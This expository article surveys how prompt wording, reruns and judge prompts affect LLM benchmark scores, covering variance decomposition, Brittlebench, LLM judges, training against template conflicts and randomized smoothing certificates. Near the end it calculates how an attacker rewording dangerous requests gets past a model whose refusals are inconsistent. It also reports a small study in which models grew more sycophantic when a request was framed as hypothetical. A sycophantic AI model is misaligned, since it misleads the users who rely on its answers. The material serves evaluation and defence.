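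The scores of different wordings would vary even if no wording were better than another, so this variation has to be subtracted to estimate the wording part. Suppose ten wordings of the same 1,000 items give scores with a variance of 4.4, and the interaction and run parts together have a variance of 400. Those two parts contribute 400/1,000 = 0.4 to the variance of the scores, which leaves 4.0 for wording. On a benchmark of 100 items they would contribute 4.0, so a standard deviation of 2 points between prompts could occur without any general wording effect.

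The fewer wordings a test uses, the less precisely it can estimate how much scores vary with wording. If wording effects follow a bell curve with a true standard deviation of 2 points, an estimate from ten wordings will usually fall between 1.1 and 2.9, even with unlimited items. An estimate from two wordings could fall anywhere from 0.1 to 4.5. Messing suggests a pilot with 30 items, two wordings and three runs, but only to find out which source of variation is largest. The pilot takes 180 calls and costs less than a dollar. Even with three wordings, Messing's 95% intervals can contain the true value only 80% to 90% of the time unless the tester corrects them by simulation.

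### Telling an interaction from an unstable answer

A model that gets an item right with five of ten wordings may know the answer but misread the other five wordings, or it may be guessing with a 50% chance of being right each time. One run per wording produces the same data in both cases. As Stanford AIMS Lab explains, no statistical method can separate the interaction between item and wording from run-to-run variation without repeated runs. Sending each prompt again distinguishes the two cases, because a model that misreads five wordings will fail on those five again, while a guessing model will fail on a different set.

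Run-to-run variation is often too large to ignore. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured it for pairs of models that answered the same questions. Similar models tend to do badly on the same questions, so comparing them question by question removes much of the variation caused by question difficulty, and most of what remains is run-to-run variation. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from rerunning the models. For two models trained from the same starting point and tested on repairing real software, the ratio was about a sixth. On the 164 problems of HumanEval, pairing the answers and averaging over several runs reduced the smallest difference a tester could reliably detect from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

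With enough runs, the parts come apart cleanly. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 runs of each. The models included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers scored the same responses in two ways:

| Source of variance | Originality of the ideas | Number of ideas |
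|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Model | 41% | 51% |
| Model-by-prompt interaction | 12% | 11% |
| Rerunning the same prompt | 11% | 34% |

The prompt's share of the variance was nine times as large for one measure as for the other, so it makes little sense to quote a single share for a model's output. Some of the ten prompts also added instructions that the original lacked, such as to avoid generic ideas or adopt a creative persona. The 36% therefore measures how well prompts can steer a model, and only partly how sensitive the model is to wording.

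### Brittlebench: about half of the variance

Romanou and colleagues designed Brittlebench to separate hard items from sensitivity to the prompt. They tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and six open models on six benchmarks, with 15 kinds of change in four groups:

- **Word-level changes:** typos, missing function words, extra spaces, and split or merged words.
- **Padding:** quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at both ends of the prompt.
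- **Additions:** a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory paraphrase.
- **Paraphrases:** new vocabulary, new sentence structure, or a free rewrite by GPT-4o.

Some of these changes are severe. The typo setting gives every word a 50% chance of an error, and the padding puts five characters at each end. The prompts nearly always kept their meaning, at least by the study's definition. GPT-5, acting as a judge, checked 2,400 prompts with the four riskiest changes and found five that had lost something necessary, for instance because a change had broken up "greater than".

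Average accuracy fell most for Llama-3.1-8B, from 43.5% to 21.9%, when quotation marks surrounded the prompt. With worked examples in the prompt, the same marks lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 27 points. For the two commercial models, the average losses from word-level changes given earlier (6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for GPT-5) depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks. When the researchers resampled the six benchmarks, the 95% intervals ran from 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude and from 4.1 to 17.2 for GPT-5.

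A single change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases, but this includes cases where only two adjacent models swapped places, so the rank correlations are more informative. They averaged 0.91 for extra spaces around punctuation, meaning the order stayed nearly intact, and 0.63 for added line breaks.

The damage can also accumulate when changes are combined. Pairs of changes lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU by up to about 45%, and the result depended on which change came first. The researchers tested pairs only on this one small model and one benchmark, so the figure is little evidence about Claude or GPT-5. In programming tasks, the models copied errors from the prompt into their code. Word-level changes reduced Llama-3.3-70B's success rate on HumanEval from 47.6% to 1.8%, because it wrote, for example, "numbe r" where the program needed "number".

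For the split of variance, let $q_i$ be the share of prompt variants with which a model gets item $i$ right. Romanou and colleagues calculate

$$V_{\text{item}}=\mathrm{Var}(q_i),\qquad V_{\text{prompt}}=\text{average of }q_i(1-q_i),$$

and define brittleness as $V_{\text{prompt}}/(V_{\text{item}}+V_{\text{prompt}})$. An item that a model always gets right, or always gets wrong, adds nothing to $V_{\text{prompt}}$. For a single benchmark with many variants, this is PromptSensiScore divided by its ceiling of $2a(1-a)$, where $a$ is the accuracy. The division removes the advantage that very accurate models have on that index.

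Brittleness was about half for most of the open models, large and small, and over 25% for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. It also differed between benchmarks. Prompt changes accounted for more than half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA, while differences between items dominated on the other four.

These shares are upper limits on the effect of wording, because the researchers ran each prompt only once and $V_{\text{prompt}}$ therefore includes the interaction and the run-to-run variation as well as the wording part. They ran Claude at temperature 0, which reduces run-to-run variation but doesn't remove it. They also note that a harsher set of changes would automatically raise the shares, so brittleness is useful for comparing models on the same changes but isn't a fixed property of any one model.

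GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its results may understate how robust it is to wording changes when it reasons more. The only direct evidence on the effect of reasoning comes from Claude Opus 4.5, where step-by-step reasoning slightly reduced the average loss under three word-level changes, from 2.8 points to 2.4. GPT-5 could well behave differently.

### Total evaluation error: 2.7% on MMLU

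Messing applies generalizability theory to the whole process of testing a model and calls this approach total evaluation error. The statistical model has terms for items, prompt wordings, temperatures and language models, for most of the interactions between pairs of these, and for repeated runs. Messing treats items and wordings as random draws from larger populations, and temperature and the choice of language model as fixed decisions. A tester should report the effects of these decisions separately because averaging over items does not remove them.

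Messing tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek Chat v3.1 on MMLU with varied instructions. With the four wordings that counted as exchangeable, the wording terms made up 2.7% of the variance of the average score.

The other main result concerns AILuminate, a benchmark that checks whether models respond safely to hazardous requests. Messing took 36 of its requests and collected responses from GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek Chat v3.1. Removing three refusals left 141 request-response pairs. Three LLM judges classified each pair as safe or unsafe, using five wordings of the judging instructions and three temperatures, with eight runs of each combination, for a total of 50,760 verdicts. Disagreement between judges about particular responses accounted for 44% of the variance, and prompt wording accounted for less than 5%.

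This result shows that rewording the instructions to a judge changes few verdicts. Only those instructions varied, while the hazardous requests stayed the same, as did the responses, which the tested models had written before the judging began. The result therefore provides no evidence on whether a model that refuses a hazardous request would also refuse a paraphrase of it, and a safety claim about the model requires that evidence.

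The figure is probably too low, even for judges. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the variants from a single seed instruction, so they may share its quirks, and Messing treats the estimates of prompt sensitivity as a lower bound.

The D-study for AILuminate uses the variance components to estimate the standard error of different designs. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the error by 49% but require nine times as many scores. The full design, with five wordings and eight runs, would require 120 times as many scores as the simplest one and reduce the error by only another 3%.

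### NIST's approach and the choice of scale

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has also proposed splitting the variance. Its *New Report* (February 2026) summarises the NIST publication AI 800-3, which distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy, two things that testers often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. The margin of error for generalized accuracy is larger because it includes the uncertainty from the choice of benchmark questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

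NIST recommends estimating generalized accuracy with generalized linear mixed models (GLMMs) and demonstrates them with 22 frontier models on three benchmarks. A GLMM describes the log-odds of a right answer, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, as a sum of effects, such as the language model's ability and the question's difficulty. GLMMs require more assumptions than a plain average, but they give narrower margins of error if those assumptions hold.

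They also split the variance into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. The language models averaged roughly 83% on each of two BIG-bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about tables and the other with logical fallacies. The averages alone don't show that the models' results on any one question were more consistent in the table task, or that its questions differed more from each other in difficulty.

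This two-way split has no separate term for wording. If a tester asks every question with the same template, generalized accuracy covers new questions but not new wordings. A tester could add a wording term to the sum, as Messing does in a simpler model that works directly with probabilities.

Each source's share of the variation depends on whether the tester uses log-odds or probabilities. A wording that lowers the log-odds by 0.5 reduces a 50% chance of success to 38%, but a 97% chance only to 95%, so the same effect looks much smaller on an easy benchmark when measured in percentage points. In the AILuminate data, where 94% of the verdicts were "safe", switching from probabilities to log-odds raised the share due to judge disagreement from 44% to 87%. The order of the sources stayed the same, so their ranking is more trustworthy than the percentages.

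### How "half" and "2.7%" can both be right

| | Romanou and colleagues | Messing, MMLU | Messing, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share due to prompts | About half for most open models, over 25% for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 | 2.7% | Under 5% |
| Share of what | Variance of single answers | Variance of the average score | Variance of single verdicts |
| What varied | Prompts to the tested models, with 15 kinds of change | Instructions to the tested models, in four wordings | Instructions to the judges, in five wordings |
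| Interaction and run-to-run variation | Counted as prompt variance | Separate terms | Separate terms |

The prompts themselves explain some of the gap. Errors in half the words of a question are likely to do more harm than a polite rewrite of the instructions. But the two figures could come from the very same answers. Imagine that a model with 85% accuracy answers 200 items in four wordings, once each, and that the wording effect has a standard deviation of 0.67 points:

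| Source | Variance of single answers | Divided by | Variance of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 640 | 200 | 3.20 |
| Wording | 0.45 | 4 | 0.11 |
| Interaction and reruns | 634.55 | 800 | 0.79 |
| Total | 1,275 | | 4.10 |

Brittlebench's method would add the second and third rows of the middle column, giving 50% as the share of variance caused by prompts. Someone who looked only at the wording row of the last column would report 2.7%. Both figures would be correct, because wording often changes the answers to individual items in this example, but the changes nearly cancel out in the average, as they do for a model that gets each item right with a fixed probability in every wording.

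The 2.7% also depends on the length of the test. With 14,000 items, about the size of the full MMLU, the first and third rows of the last column would fall almost to zero, and the same wording effect would make up 66% of the variance. But the standard error would fall from 2.0 points to 0.4, so a larger share from wording does not by itself make a score less reliable.

Other studies use different denominators. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, gave questions from international values surveys to 12 models and divided each model's combined variation from rewording and rerunning by the spread between models. The variation exceeded the spread for 49 of 117 combinations of a model and a question. To get a cautious upper limit, they added the two standard deviations instead of the variances, which overstates the combined variation if the two sources are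 independent. The ratio helps in deciding whether a survey can tell models apart, but replacing the 12 models with more similar ones would raise it, even if no model's own answers varied more.

Someone checking whether an average score is accurate should therefore look at the variance of the average, while someone who will ask a model one important question should look at the variance of single answers, including the interaction and the reruns. A reader can't convert one into the other from percentages alone, but can if the tester publishes the four variances in points, along with the numbers of items, wordings and runs.

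## Whether the variation lies in the model or in the scoring

A score depends on both what the model writes and how the tester marks it. Suppose a model works out the train journey correctly with two wordings of the prompt, but writes "2 hours 35 minutes" for one and "155 minutes" for the other. A program that searches for "2 hours 35 minutes" will mark the second answer wrong, and the model will look sensitive to wording even though both answers are correct. Researchers disagree about how much of the published variation arises this way, and a developer needs to know this to decide whether to fix the model or the marking.

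### The case for an artifact

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that rigid scoring causes much of the prompt sensitivity that earlier studies reported. For each of six benchmarks, they had GPT-4o write 12 prompt templates. They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama-3.1, Qwen2, Gemma-2 and Ministral), and also GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

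The researchers compared two ways of marking. In the older method, used for multiple-choice questions, software calculates how likely the model is to continue the prompt with each option and counts the most likely option as the model's choice, without reading a written answer. In the newer method, the model writes freely and an LLM judge, here Gemini 2.0 Flash, decides whether the text matches the correct answer.

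On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the older method gave Gemma-2 scores from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. Twelve scores spread evenly from 25% to 90% would have a standard deviation of only about 20 points, so many of Gemma-2's scores under the older method must have been close to either 90% or 25%, which is what guessing among four options would score. This looks more like the older method failing on some templates than Gemma-2 understanding some wordings slightly less well. One of the templates asks for an answer of the form "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that follows this instruction will start with "I", so the probability of "A" or "B" as the next token is a poor measure of its choice.

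The rankings also became steadier. Hua and colleagues compared the rankings from each pair of templates with Spearman's correlation,

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_k d_k^2}{K(K^2-1)},$$

where $K$ is the number of models and $d_k$ is the difference between model $k$'s two ranks. With four models, swapping two neighbours gives 0.8 and reversing the whole order gives −1. For the four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average correlation rose from 0.30 with the older method to 0.92 with the judge. With the older method, changing the option labels from letters to numbers had been enough to reverse the order completely.

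The improvement was smaller on GPQA, which has harder questions. The same four models' average correlation rose from 0.15 to only 0.50, so their ranking still depended heavily on the template. The correlation across all seven models was higher, at 0.90, but probably because the commercial models are easy to tell apart from the open ones.

Good marking doesn't require a language model. On MATH, a set of competition maths problems, a program that simplifies expressions and recognises equivalent ones gave a correlation of 0.96, the same as the language model judge. But the usual program for NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, counts shared words, so it gives half marks to "Fifty years" when the expected answer is "50 years".

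Hua and colleagues also tested two older models to see whether newer models had become more robust. When the judge scored the answers, Llama-2-7B's standard deviation fell from 14.1 points to 1.8, so the older model had varied less than its original scores suggested. This is a good reason to recheck large spreads from 2023 and 2024 wherever researchers used rigid scoring. The result is weaker evidence about users' prompts, because GPT-4o's templates were tidy and had none of the typing errors that hurt performance so much in Brittlebench.

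The form of an answer can also matter in its own right. Some software stops a request only if a safety filter replies "BLOCK". A model that writes a sensible paragraph instead has failed as a filter, but a lenient judge would mark its answer correct.

### What people found in the same answers

Hua and colleagues had three students mark a sample of the answers. For each benchmark, the sample covered one model's answers to 50 questions with all 12 templates. The students' majority verdicts agreed closely with the judge's (Cohen's kappa of 0.92), but only 73% of the questions got the same grade with every template. The share was 88% on SimpleQA, 86% on ARC-Challenge, 68% on MATH and 52% on GPQA.

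The researchers treat this as further evidence that templates hardly matter. But it also means that 27% of the questions, and 48% on GPQA, switched between right and wrong at least once, even when people did the marking. Requiring the same grade 12 times is a strict test, though. A model with an independent 95% chance of answering a question correctly with each template would get it right with all 12 only 54% of the time. On MATH, the templates also came with different worked examples, so more than the wording changed.

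On ARC-Challenge, the hand-marked answers came from Gemma-2, whose total score had a standard deviation of only 0.5 points, yet 14% of its sampled questions changed grade. These changes largely cancel out in the total. If 140 of 1,000 items were right half the time, independently for each template, and the rest never changed, the total score would have a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The judge therefore removed a large false variation in the totals, but some of the variation in individual answers was real.

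### Paraphrasing the questions themselves

Faghih and colleagues measured that remaining variation on a larger scale in 2026. They reworded the questions but left the instructions around them unchanged, and tested 13 models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, two Llama 3 models, Qwen-2.5-7B and six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. All the models ran with deterministic decoding, which always picks the most likely token.

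Rigid scoring is unlikely to explain their results. For mathematics, the researchers treated equivalent numbers such as 0.25 and 1/4 as the same answer. For factual questions, four judge models graded each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A grade counted only if at least three judges, including both OpenAI models, agreed on it.

Let $Y_{ij}$ be 1 if the model answers question $i$ correctly in wording $j$, and 0 otherwise. With $N$ questions and $n_i$ wordings of question $i$, including the original, the study's three main measures are

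$$A_{\text{average}}=\frac1N\sum_i\frac1{n_i}\sum_jY_{ij},\qquad A_{\text{strict}}=\frac1N\sum_i\min_jY_{ij},\qquad A_{\text{any}}=\frac1N\sum_i\max_jY_{ij}.$$

Strict accuracy counts a question only if the model gets it right in every wording. Any-variant accuracy counts it if the model gets it right in at least one. The gap between them can be wide, as it is here on SimpleQA and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions:

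| Model and benchmark | Original wording | Average | Strict | Any variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3% | 37.4% | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 73.7% | 58.5% | 85.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, TruthfulQA | 65.2% | 61.3% | 44.1% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3-32B with long reasoning, TruthfulQA | 81.8% | 80.3% | 69.8% | 87.6% |

Average accuracy was usually within 5 points of the score on the original wording, and never more than 7.3 points away. Individual answers changed much more. The mismatch rate, which is the share of questions whose grade on the original wording differs from the most common grade across all wordings, reached 23%. The share of paraphrase sets with conflicting grades reached 47%. Both maximums came from small Qwen3 models. Across benchmarks, GPT-4.1 had a mismatch rate of 3% to 14% and conflicting grades in 8% to 30% of paraphrase sets.

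On 1,040 SimpleQA questions, replacing each of GPT-4.1's original grades with the most common one turned about 45 correct answers into failures and about 46 failures into correct answers. These changes nearly cancelled out, so accuracy moved by only 0.1 points. The 91 questions are about 9% of the test. The full mismatch rate was 13.9%, because other answers switched between wrong and not attempted. Those switches don't affect accuracy, but they matter to a user who would rather hear "I don't know" than something false.

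Some of the measured instability may come from the paraphrases. A single faulty paraphrase can lower a strict score, and if 2% of paraphrases change the meaning, about 15% of sets of eight will contain at least one that does. When GPT-5 also had to approve every paraphrase, GPT-4.1-mini's mismatch rate on GSM8K fell from 2.7% to 1.4%, while the rates for the weakest models hardly changed. Run-to-run variation could also contribute, even with deterministic decoding. Adding wordings can only lower strict accuracy, as with the worst score in Cao and colleagues' study, and can only raise any-variant accuracy.

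Faghih and colleagues interpret any-variant accuracy as knowledge that the model has but can't always retrieve, since a blind guess at a free-form answer is rarely right. They tested this by having models paraphrase SimpleQA questions before answering them. Six of seven models got more answers right, but the gains were small and sometimes came with more wrong answers. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2% because it declined far fewer questions.

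Long reasoning made the Qwen3 models more consistent on average, but not on every benchmark. It lowered Qwen3-32B's mismatch rate on TruthfulQA from 13.7% to 9.5%, but raised it on SimpleQA from 15.0% to 20.5%. Reasoning seems to help more when a model can work out the answer than when it has to recall an obscure fact.

### The judges are sensitive to wording too

An LLM judge also receives a prompt, and rewording that prompt can change its verdicts. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reported tests of five judge models (GPT-4o, GPT-oss-120B, Llama 3.3, Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3-VL) on 12 datasets, with five wordings of each judging prompt. It measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is similar to Cohen's kappa but allows more than two raters. When a judge received the same prompt five times, kappa was 0.89. Across the five wordings, kappa was 0.24 in the paper's headline result and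 averaged 0.40 in its breakdown by judge and task. Ten people given the same reworded instructions reached 0.80.

Fleiss' kappa exaggerates disagreement on long scales because it counts a 7 and an 8 out of ten as a full disagreement. Kappa also varied with the type of task, averaging 0.69 when judges checked whether an answer followed from a source and 0.47 when they checked it against a correct answer. It was between 0.26 and 0.39 for more subjective qualities, such as whether a reply was interesting.

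This doesn't overturn the findings of Hua and colleagues. They gave their judge the same instructions for every template, so the wording of those instructions can't explain differences between templates. Their judge also made a simple choice between match and no match. In *Prompt Lottery*, the verdict from the default prompt was the same as the majority verdict across wordings in 94.7% of yes/no cases, but in only 44% of cases on graded scales. Messing likewise found that rewording a judge's instructions changed few safe/unsafe verdicts.

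The choice of judge can still affect how sensitive a model appears. On ARC-Challenge, Gemini 2.0 Flash's standard deviation across templates was 2.0 points when it marked its own answers and 0.5 points when GPT-4o-mini marked them. For the other six models, the two judges gave almost the same result.

Rewording a judging prompt can also change which model ranks first. On SQuAD v2, a reading test, the positions of four models changed in 43% of comparisons between judging prompts, and GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third depending on the prompt. On one set of everyday dialogues, however, the ranking never changed.

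One remedy is to combine the verdicts from several wordings. On three datasets with human ratings, the researchers compared four ways of getting a score and calculated each one's correlation with the ratings:

| Dataset | Default prompt only | Average of five prompts | Majority verdict, other items dropped | Majority verdict, otherwise the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upheld | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
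| Topical-Chat | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| LLM-Arena | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

Dropping the items without a majority gives the highest correlations, partly because it removes difficult cases. Across the graded tasks, 41% of items had no majority, and a safety test can't discard that many cases, especially the ones the judges disagree on. Among the methods that keep every item, the plain average did best on two of the three datasets.

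Using five prompts takes five times as many calls as using one. The researchers trained a small classifier to predict which items need more than one verdict, which reduced the average to about two calls per item and recovered 86% of the decisions. They did not compare five wordings with five sampled verdicts from a single wording, so some of the benefit may come simply from judging more often.

Lowering the temperature makes a judge's verdicts more repeatable but can make them more dependent on wording. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, explain this with two prompts that tilt the judge slightly in opposite directions. Suppose a judge that compares answers A and B picks A 60% of the time with one prompt and 40% with the other. At temperature 0 it will always pick A with the first prompt and B with the second, so its verdict is repeatable for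 each prompt but depends entirely on which prompt is used.

To measure this, the researchers let $P_k$ be the list of verdict probabilities for wording $k$, averaged over both orders of the two answers, and $\bar P$ the average over all $K$ wordings. The wording effect is

$$U_{\text{prompt}}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\|P_k-\bar P\|^2.$$

When each prompt is run only a few times, run-to-run variation inflates the measured effect of wording. Feng and colleagues correct for this using how often separate runs of the same prompt agree. When the temperature of Qwen3.6-27B was lowered from 1 to 0, the chance that two such runs disagreed fell from 35% to 0.6%. The corrected wording effect rose from 0.011 to 0.054, while the uncorrected effect was about 0.055 at both temperatures. The correction can also change which judge looks more sensitive to wording. In another test, it was Qwen3.6 before the correction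 and Gemma-3 after it.

### Whether training can settle the question

If training a model makes its scores steadier while the marking stays the same, that does not necessarily mean the model caused the earlier variation. Sadrieh (July 2026) provides a test case. He trained four Llama and Qwen3 models, two with about 1 billion parameters or fewer and two with 8 billion, on 48 datasets, using several templates for each, and tested them on 11 new datasets.

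During training, software calculates the gradient, which specifies how each of the model's parameters (its internal numbers) should change to reduce the error. Sadrieh found that different templates of the same items often implied opposite changes to the same parameter. In the smaller Llama model, at least two templates conflicted on 57% of the parameters, and averaging the templates' gradients made the update about a fifth smaller.

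One of his methods, Prompt-TIES, handles these conflicts in three steps:

1. It sets the smallest 20% of the values in each template's gradient to zero.
2. For each parameter, it adds up the remaining values and notes whether the sum is positive or negative.
3. It averages only the values with that sign.

If three templates give a parameter the values 3, 2 and −4, the ordinary average is about 0.3. Their sum is positive, so Prompt-TIES averages only the positive values, 3 and 2, to get 2.5.

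Prompt-TIES and a similar method roughly halved the variance of each item's score across templates in the two small models. They had no such advantage in the 8-billion-parameter models, which Sadrieh trained with a technique that adjusts only a small set of added parameters. Even in the small models, the gap between the best and worst templates' total scores hardly changed. About 54% of the variation in individual items came from templates that helped on some items and hurt on others, which a comparison of total scores would not show.

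Because the marking stayed the same, the training must have changed the models' outputs. That alone doesn't show that the models had misunderstood some wordings. The main marking program, Rouge-L, measures how much of the expected text appears in the answer in the same order. A model that always solved the train problem but sometimes wrote "155 minutes" could learn to write "2 hours 35 minutes" every time. That would remove its measured sensitivity without improving its understanding.

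Sadrieh's results contain some evidence against this explanation. The comparison models had trained on the same templates, so they had the same chance to learn the expected form. He also read the smaller Llama model's answers to six items whose answers had varied most under ordinary training. Both versions of the model always gave one of the two permitted answers, so the form of the answers did not cause the variation. After Prompt-TIES, the model gave the same answer with every template on four of the six items, one of which it got wrong every time. At least on these few items, the training made the choice of answer more consistent, but not always more correct.

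A better test would score the answers from before and after training in more than one way. Sadrieh also scored the models by the probability of each permitted answer, and the gap between the best and worst templates narrowed for all four models. Hua and colleagues, however, found that scoring by probability greatly exaggerated sensitivity. The results probably differ because Sadrieh's models had learned to give the answer directly, while several of Hua and colleagues' templates asked for the choice inside a longer phrase. Neither scoring method is therefore stricter in general, and a claim that training has made a model robust should hold under both.

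### A small test of alignment evaluations

Most of this evidence concerns factual questions and mathematics. In mid-2026, participants in an AI safety training programme spent five days testing whether wording affects alignment evaluations, which measure a model's behaviour rather than its knowledge. They tested 14 models for honesty, attempts to persuade, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). GPT-4o-mini wrote 26 variations of each base prompt, with changes ranging from typos and formatting to tone and sentiment, and LLM judges scored the replies.

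The results were inconclusive. Rewording the prompt raised scores in some models and tests and lowered them in others, more capable models were not consistently steadier, and larger changes to the prompt did not reliably have larger effects. In the sycophancy test, nearly all the models' scores changed more between wordings than between repeats of the original prompt. This pattern was weaker in the other two tests. Presenting a request as hypothetical consistently increased sycophancy, especially in the less capable models, though a few Llama models account for much of that trend.

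The study was too small to detect moderate effects. It used two base prompts for honesty, two for persuasion and three for sycophancy, and ran each variation four times. In the honesty test, each model therefore had only eight yes/no verdicts per variation, with a standard error of up to 18 percentage points. Many scores were also close to 0 or 1 already, which left little room for change in one direction. The results are a reason to run a larger study, but they don't show whether alignment evaluations are robust or fragile.

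### Which kind of stability a claim needs

A model's total score can stay stable when the prompt is reworded even though its individual answers change. The total is enough for choosing between two models, or for estimating how often a model fails over many requests.

Strict accuracy is more informative than the average for someone who relies on a single reply, such as a doctor asking about one patient, provided that the paraphrases are valid and the tester reports how many there were. Any-variant accuracy is the relevant measure for a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

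A model can refuse the same share of requests in every wording without refusing the same requests each time, and for a safeguard this difference can matter a lot. Suppose two models each refuse 95% of a set of dangerous requests in every wording. Model A always fails on the same 5% of requests, so an attacker gains nothing by rewording them. Model B has an independent 5% chance of failing on each wording of each request. An attacker who tries eight wordings will get past Model B on $1-0.95^8$, or about 34%, of the requests, compared with 5% for Model A.

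## Randomized smoothing and what its guarantees cover

Averages and indices describe the wordings that a tester tried, or others drawn in the same way. They can't rule out rare bad wordings that an attacker might find. Randomized smoothing can rule out some of these, but only by changing the system. The developer runs the model on many randomly altered copies of each input and returns the majority answer. If the majority is large enough, the developer can produce a proof, called a certificate, that no input within a certain distance of the original would change the result.

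### Noise, votes and a radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the method its standard form, which applies to image classifiers. A computer stores an image as a long list of numbers, and changes too small for people to see can make a classifier give the wrong class. Certifying an image $x$ takes four steps:

1. Add a random number, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, to every value in the image. Classify 100 noisy copies made this way and note the most common class, $A$.
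2. Classify another 100,000 noisy copies and count how many fall in class $A$.
3. From this count, calculate a lower bound $p_A$ on the true share of noisy copies in class $A$, with 99.9% confidence.
4. If $p_A$ is above 0.5, convert it into a radius. Otherwise, give no certificate.

Let $f$ be the original classifier and $g$ the smoothed one, which returns the class that $f$ gives most often to noisy copies. If $p_B$ is an upper bound on the share of any other class, the theorem says that $g(x+\delta)=A$ for every change $\delta$ with

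$$\|\delta\|<R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

Here $\|\delta\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on the standard bell curve with a share $p$ of the area to its left. The other classes together can have at most $1-p_A$ of the votes, so setting $p_B$ to this value simplifies the radius to $R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. With noise of $\sigma=0.5$ and a lower bound of 0.99 on $p_A$, the radius is 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16. A radius of 1 covers changing one pixel by 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

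The proof rests on the fact that moving the image by $\delta$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. If the move is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds overlap, and most copies could have come from either. Cohen and colleagues worked out which classifier, among all those that put 99% of the old cloud in class $A$, would lose the most votes in the move. For that worst classifier, the share of votes for $A$ falls to

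$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right).$$

At a distance of 1 this is $\Phi(2.326-2)$, or 63%, still a majority. At 1.16 it falls to 50%, where the certificate ends. The argument requires no assumptions about the network, unlike the gradient bound, which is reliable only for very similar inputs. No method that uses only the vote shares could certify a larger radius.

The noise makes the classifier less accurate. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the best smoothed classifier for a radius of 0.5 was right on 67% of the images and had a certified radius of at least 0.5 on 49%. For a radius of 3, which required four times as much noise, these figures fell to 44% and 12%. Certifying one photograph took 110 seconds.

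### What "probabilistic" means here

People describe these guarantees as probabilistic, but the numbers in the example mean three different things.

The 0.99 is a vote share, meaning that at least 99% of the noisy copies get the same class. It isn't the probability that the class is right. A classifier that labeled every image a dog would have a vote share of 100%, even when the image shows something else.

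The 99.9% is the confidence in the estimate of that share. The procedure samples 100,000 copies out of infinitely many, and an unlucky sample can make the vote look more one-sided than it is. This should produce a false certificate in at most one run in 1,000, so a developer who certifies 1,000 images should expect up to one false certificate. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound on the share is $0.001^{1/100{,}000}$, or about 0.99993, so the radius can't exceed 1.9 with this amount of noise. More samples raise this limit only slowly.

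If the estimate is sound, the majority class is the same for every image within the radius of 1.16, including the one an attacker would most like to use. A bound on the failure rate over a distribution of prompts, by contrast, allows rare failures anywhere in that distribution.

The guarantee for every image applies to an ideal vote over infinitely many copies, but a working system counts a limited number. An attacker who stays inside the radius can't change the ideal winner but can push the vote close to a tie, and Cohen and colleagues' software then declines to answer. Even without an attacker, the software with one setting declined to classify 12% of ordinary photographs when it used 100 copies of each, and 1% when it used 10,000.

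### Masking words instead of adding noise

Smoothing needs a different form for text because words, unlike pixels, have no numeric brightness to which noise can be added. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) calls this kind of noise ill-defined for tokens. The most common solution is to hide words. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, first developed this approach for images, by blanking out pixels, and Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, applied it to text. The system makes many copies of a text, keeps $k$ randomly chosen words in each, masks the rest, and takes the majority class across the copies.

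Suppose an attacker replaces $d$ of the $h$ words. A copy that keeps none of the replaced words is identical to a copy of the original text, so the classifier gives it the same class. Only the other copies can change their votes, and their share is

$$\Delta=1-\binom{h-d}{k}\Big/\binom{h}{k}.$$

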